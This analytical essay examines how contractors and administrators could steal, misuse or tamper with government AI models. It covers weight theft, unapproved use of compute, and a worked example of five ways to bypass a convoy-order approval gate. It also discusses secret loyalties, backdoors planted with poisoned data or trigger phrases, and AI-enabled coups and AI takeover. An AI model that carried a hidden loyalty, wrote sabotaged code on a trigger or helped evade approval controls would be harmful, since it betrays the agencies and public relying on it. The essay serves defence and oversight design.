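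Before RAND published the study, a Meta model had leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. At least one of them, and arguably both, ranked among the most capable models of the time. There is no public evidence that an administrator leaked either model.

Protection has improved since then, but the people with the most access are still hard to guard against. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to protect model weights from criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. A contractor who repairs model servers would seem to fit that definition, if contractors count as insiders.

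It is unclear whether Anthropic's policy counted employees of the cloud companies that host its models as insiders. Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, argued in a discussion there that readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's own staff, so the policy promised protection against the cloud companies' employees. Habryka estimated that counting those employees as insiders would increase the number of people the policy did not promise protection against from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. An Anthropic employee replied that far fewer outsiders had authorised access to the weights, and guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machines would have quite a hard time removing them.

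Both arguments have some merit. Authorised access is the right measure when staff are honest, but an administrator's technical rights often exceed what the organisation intended, as auditors found at Customs and Border Protection. An agency buying a model should ask which of the supplier's promises apply to the people who maintain the servers.

Instead of the weights, a thief might take the know-how that goes into building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel from RAND, identifies 44 ways to steal this know-how. It concludes that know-how is much harder to contain than weights because it exists in code, messages and people's heads and can leak in a conversation. Prosecutors have since accused a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer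 Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

An agency that only runs a model has little of this know-how to lose, but it does have logs of what its staff ask. At an intelligence agency, those logs may be worth more to a spy than the model, because a few pages of analysts' requests could show a foreign service which people and places the agency is interested in. An administrator can copy them as easily as any other document.

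### Running the model without permission

An administrator who cannot get the model out of the building may still be able to use it there. Three controls matter most: the accounts that may send requests, the logs, and the *job scheduler*, a program that decides when and on which processors each job runs. Someone who manages all three could open an account for an unapproved purpose, give its jobs priority and then tamper with the logs.

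A contractor might do this for a motive as petty as private consulting work. An insider directed by a foreign service could do much more harm if the model can search the agency's files. Snowden took documents in bulk and left journalists to sort through them. A model could search the same files on the agency's own computers and pick out the few pages the service wanted, so the insider would have much less to carry away.

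Computing use leaves traces because large models need expensive processors that other people are waiting to use. If an agency has 800 processors, an unapproved job that occupies 80 of them for ten hours uses about 4 percent of the day's capacity. The job should show up in the scheduler's records and the power readings, and other users may complain that their work is late. If the agency rents the processors, the job may also show up in the bill.

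Small jobs are much harder to spot by monitoring load. Five hundred short questions among a million a day would add 0.05 percent, less than the normal day-to-day variation. To find them, someone would have to examine the requests or notice that an account had no good reason to exist.

These records are most useful when different people keep them. An administrator might be able to edit the scheduler's history but probably doesn't also control the power meter and the cloud company's invoices. That separation may be missing on an air-gapped network run by one small team.

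RAND's recommendations against theft would help here too. They include logging every sensitive use of a model, watching for unusual patterns and limiting the number of requests from one set of credentials. The limit seems aimed mainly at people who try to reproduce a model from its answers. It would restrain someone with one ordinary account but not an administrator who can create accounts or raise the limit, so another person should have to approve those changes.

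Even a complete log may record an action under the wrong person's name, as the cases of Snowden and Lemma show, so an agency should check the log against other evidence, such as door records.

### Which danger has the best evidence?

Of the things an administrator could do to a government AI model, altering it has the strongest support from cases involving AI. xAI has twice blamed unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt, and ByteDance has accused an intern of sabotaging training. Both companies were describing their own staff, and no court seems to have tested either account. Prompt changes by insiders are documented, but the evidence that an administrator could plant a hidden loyalty in a government model comes only from experiments.

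Copying the model ranks second among the things an administrator could do to it. For government systems in general, copying would rank first, since Snowden, Lemma and the CIA engineer Joshua Schulte all copied secret files. Models have leaked too, but there is no public case of an administrator stealing the weights of a government model. Copying weights is technically not much different from copying files, so the lack of a case is only mildly reassuring.

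The evidence is weakest for unapproved operation. As far as the public record shows, none of the contractors in the known cases ran a government AI model without permission, and the argument that someone could is based on how accounts and schedulers work. But such misuse might seldom become public, because it destroys nothing and need not leak secrets to the press, and an employer that discovered it could dismiss the person without telling anyone why.

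## Could maintenance access get round the approval rules for government AI?

It could, unless someone outside the maintenance team controls part of the approval system. Nobody has publicly shown a contractor doing this to a government AI model, so the argument depends on how such systems work and on what administrators have done to other systems. It has four steps:

1. An approval gate is, in practice, a program with a list of approvers and a setting for how many of them must authorise a command before it runs.
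2. Administrators install, patch and repair that program, so they can usually change it.
3. Administrators also maintain the model and its system prompt, and the approvers may have little to go on except the model's answers.
4. An administrator may therefore be able to run a command that nobody approved, or get people to approve something other than what they think they are approving.

### Two officers and a fuel convoy

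Suppose a military headquarters uses an AI model to plan fuel convoys. The model drafts an order and a short summary of it. The gate holds the order until two officers read the summary and approve the order with their smart cards. It then passes the order to the dispatch system, which sends the drivers their destinations.

An administrator who wanted to send a convoy to the wrong depot could:

- lower the number of approvals from two to zero, send the order, then restore the setting
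- add two invented officers to the list of approvers
- send the order straight to the dispatch system with the gate's own password
- reclassify changes of route as routine, so that they need no approval
- edit the system prompt so that the summary names the right depot while the order names the wrong one

The edited prompt is the hardest of these to notice because the approval gate still works as designed. Two real officers approve, the log records two valid approvals, and investigators would probably suspect the officers first.

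In a better design, each officer's card signs the exact text of the order, and the dispatch system checks both signatures before it acts. An administrator who changes the gate then still cannot get an order carried out, because they cannot produce the signatures. This works only if the gate's administrators do not also maintain the dispatch system, and if the officers read the order itself on a device those administrators do not control. Even then, an administrator could make the model exaggerate the danger on one road, and the officers would read and sign an order based on false information.

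As an invented example, suppose each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing to send an improper order in a given year. If sending the order requires both officers, the chance that both are willing is 1 in a million. If any of ten administrators can change the gate alone, the chance that at least one is willing is about 1 in 100. Requiring two administrators for every change would reduce the risk to about 1 in 22,000.

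These figures assume that the risks are independent, which would not be true if a superior ordered the whole team to cooperate.

### Who might try it?

| Who | What the record supports | What remains conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A lone administrator | Prosecutors said the CIA engineer Joshua Schulte restored access that his managers had removed; xAI said somebody got past its review of prompt changes | Using such a change to issue a government command |
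| A foreign state acting through a vendor's staff | Ethiopian officials directed the contractor Abraham Lemma to copy secrets; Microsoft's escorts gave engineers in China a route into military systems | A state using that route, or telling an insider to alter a government model |
| Officials or executives who give administrators orders | Companies have deceived regulators for years with their employees' help | An order to bypass the approval gate of a government AI model |

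The evidence is strongest for administrators acting alone. Schulte came closest to tampering with an approval gate, because he changed the permissions themselves, but he did so to copy files. One person could probably manage the convoy trick, but giving a model a hidden loyalty that guided it through many different situations would take much more skill. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee considers that too hard for an individual researcher without substantial help from AI, and expects attackers to use that help.

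In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider insiders moderately likely to tamper with an AI model, because their access makes it easier although the threat of prison deters them. The threat of prison may be weaker than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to rely on the main US computer-crime law unless a foreign government is involved, and they know of no case that has tested whether that law covers an employee who corrupts a model using access the employer granted.

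Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers. States have the money and the motive, and they have sabotaged industrial control systems before, though they risk retaliation if exposed. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading AI companies acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service.

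A foreign intelligence service could also split the work between operatives who tamper with a model and insiders who trigger it. In a scenario that Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, Chinese operatives poison the public code used to train an American coding model, which then writes subtly flawed software only when it detects a trigger. One possible trigger is a secret phrase that insiders slip into the target agencies' files. Such an insider would need only the ability to save a file that the model will read, not control over the model or the approval gate. The scenario is invented, but it means that an agency cannot judge the risk from a contractor solely by the contractor's rights over the model.

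An administrator who follows orders from above may have no bad intent. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives can often override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. They cite fraud at Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen. Volkswagen is the most relevant case because its staff kept a dishonest software change quiet for years. Its engineers had installed software that cut diesel cars' emissions during official tests but not on the road. The comparison with governments is weaker because officials may also have legal authority to change an approval rule. If a minister lawfully lowers the number of approvers from two to one, the administrator who changes the setting is not bypassing the rule.

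### The theory of AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the fullest case for worrying about leaders. It argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did this work and obeyed one leader, refusal would no longer protect anyone.

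Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers:

- A leader could openly replace people with AI systems that are loyal to that leader alone.
- Somebody could give AI systems a *secret loyalty*, a hidden aim of advancing one person's or group's interests.
- A few people could have exclusive use of AI that surpasses human experts at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

They expect the plotters to be heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects, rather than maintenance contractors. An executive might tell AI workers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, until the armed forces adopted one. Contractors matter mostly because they might notice the plot. A project that no longer needed human engineers would have nobody to report it.

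*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar argument about small groups and adds, in a footnote, that insiders or outside parties who stole an AI system might also use it to seize power.

Much of this is conjecture about AI that replaces most of a state's workforce. Some parts have more support, such as the experiments with hidden loyalties that *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites.

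Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits, monitoring, security against insiders, and terms of service enforced by software. They acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, but say that nobody could remove software-enforced terms or government oversight alone. For the software-enforced terms, this is true only if the people who maintain the software answer to someone other than that leader. Otherwise, the terms have the same weakness as the convoy's approval gate.

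### Critics and later work

LessWrong readers raised several objections. One suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that leaders might use the fear of a coup to justify putting their allies in charge of AI companies. Someone replied that such alliances break easily and that spreading power is the better strategy. That is good advice, but the reply gives little reason to expect leaders to follow it.

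Limiting control of an AI system to a few trusted people doesn't help much if a hacker can impersonate one of them. Approval gates have the same weakness, because they check a credential without verifying who is using it.

A third objection was that preventing coups might do more harm than good if a human coup were only a tenth as bad as AI systems seizing power for themselves, and if it made an AI takeover less likely. One reply was that most people would oppose a coup, so a plotter would have to trust AI systems to carry it out, which would make it easier for those systems to take power. The reply seems persuasive for approval gates, since an independent record of who changed the gate helps whether the culprit is a person or an AI agent.

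*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a classifier that screens requests. The classifier lost so little robustness that the backdoor could escape testing. An agency that used AI to review commands might therefore have to guard the reviewing model as closely as the main one. The agenda advises governments to buy models from several vendors and testing tools from a separate source.

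Banerjee is fairly optimistic about using several vendors. A plotter who corrupted one company's model would probably not have corrupted its competitors' models, so an agency could give every model the same problem and investigate any disagreement. But this check offers little protection if the same contractor's administrators run all the models.

Banerjee also thinks auditors could work from a manageable list of about 25 people who would be high-priority candidates to benefit from a secret loyalty. Including technical insiders at the leading companies would add as many as 2,000 more. A list of 25 names would make the search for a hidden loyalty much easier, but the real beneficiary might not be on it.

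*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses more on who gets access. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking abilities and chose which companies could use it for defence. The post accepts that this was responsible, but warns that a private company was making the choice without agreed rules. It also warns that plotters might pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whichever company controls the best AI. One obvious way to do this would be through the company's maintenance staff.

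Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, has since argued that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes her doubting that checks and balances designed for human speeds will work on large numbers of fast AI workers, and an approval gate is a check of that kind.

### How much damage could one bypass do?

There are three good reasons to doubt that a contractor could do something drastic with a government AI model.

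Insiders have mostly copied information, as Snowden, Lemma and Schulte did. The Akhter brothers destroyed databases, but none of the contractors in the known cases tried to take command of anything. This is partly because stolen files can be sold or shared, while few contractors would have any use for a military order. They also had less opportunity, since a file server cannot be used to dispatch a convoy, and AI systems that can act on an agency's behalf are new. The record is therefore good evidence of what contractors usually want but weaker evidence of what they could do.

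**Weapons and payments have their own controls.** A missile has a crew and an arming procedure, and a government payment normally passes through a treasury system and a bank. A false order from the AI system would still have to get past these controls. How much protection they offer depends on whether the people involved check the order themselves or trust the system that sent it.

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, shows why this is uncertain. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest targets, rank them and match weapons to them. American forces struck 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds, in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. If checking a target properly took half an hour, that pace would have required 21 people checking at all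 times. A large military could manage that, and it may have checked many of the targets in advance. With fewer reviewers or less time, a reviewer could approve an altered recommendation without noticing the change.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, warned that human decisions in such a process could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, asked about a thousand targets, "are they the right targets?" Hurried approval would also help an insider, though neither Chaudhry nor Shanahan was talking about insiders.

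**Large operations need many people**, and one administrator cannot occupy a capital. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, and that AI might eventually replace even those troops. For now, armies still depend on soldiers, so this is a strong objection to the idea that a contractor could seize power.

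It is much weaker against a single harmful order, because the convoy's drivers could carry one out without joining a conspiracy, as long as they believed it was genuine. They would immediately question an instruction to surround the parliament, but probably not a change of depot, which could still do serious damage if the convoy was carrying fuel for a unit in combat.

### Contractors who refuse

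The same access can also protect the public. An administrator who can change an approval gate can also refuse to, and may be the first to notice that someone else has changed it. Splitting control between an agency and its vendor can strengthen this check. If every change needs a signature from each, neither a corrupt official nor a corrupt engineer can make one alone.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that a vendor can refuse a government but may suffer for it. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump banned the company's products from federal agencies and accused it of endangering troops. According to Scientific American, OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to loosen their safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. One vendor's refusal can delay a government, but it is unlikely to stop one that has other suppliers.

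A model can also refuse some requests because developers train it to. In the LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed that developers should never make versions without this training, so that nobody could use them for a coup. Someone replied that this was plausible and suggested making such versions only for particular tests, then deleting them. But this training would not reliably stop an administrator who has the model's weights, because further training can weaken or undo it.

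### What the vendor cannot see

A vendor can report misuse only if it knows about it. On the first day of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 120 children. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the strike "a really terrible thing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic lacked access to the details and did not know exactly how the military had used its models. But he said he thought the strike had respected the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision".

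The Next Web objected that these statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who does not know how the military used Claude cannot know whether that use followed the principle. Amodei may have been relying on the military's general rules for approving strikes, but those rules are weak evidence of what happened in a particular case. Even if a person approved the strike, that does not show how much they relied on the software.

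It is unclear whether Claude played any part in the strike. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. According to The Next Web, the Pentagon was still investigating in June and had not publicly claimed responsibility.

Amodei's ignorance is consistent with what Anthropic told the courts, that it could neither see the military's prompts nor switch off a deployed model. This lack of access reassured a judge about sabotage, but it also left the company unable to witness abuse. OpenAI says it can check how the Pentagon uses its models, which puts it in a better position to notice abuse, but some of its staff need access that an insider could misuse.

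The contractors who run the servers are often best placed to notice if someone gets round the approval rules. They may see the approval gate's settings and the logs even when the developer can see neither. Some contractors have spoken up, including the escort who repeatedly warned Microsoft that escorts could not judge the commands they entered.

### Who should have the final say?

The best argument against relying on companies to restrain a government is that they are not elected. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued that the government, not individual technology firms, should have the final say over how the government uses AI, according to an unnamed person quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A chief executive who could block a lawful order would have power over national defence that voters had not granted. The executive might also misuse that power, or a foreign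 government might pressure them to do so.

Amodei's position is closer to this than the dispute might suggest. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he argued that Congress should set formal limits because the technology was outpacing the law. If Congress did so, a vendor that refused an unlawful request would be upholding a public rule and would no longer need to rely on its private judgment.

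A hidden ability to stop a model during an operation is much harder to justify than openly declining a contract, however good the company's motives. When a vendor declines, officials can go elsewhere, but they would find out about a hidden control only when the model failed.

Reporting avoids most of the democratic objection because it leaves the decision with public officials. An agency could automatically send its inspector general a record of every change to an approval gate, and require contractors to report any change they cannot explain. Neither measure would let a company veto an order, but their effect would depend on how the inspector general responded. After Tom Schiller warned about Microsoft's escorts, DISA's inspector general referred the matter to management and closed the case.
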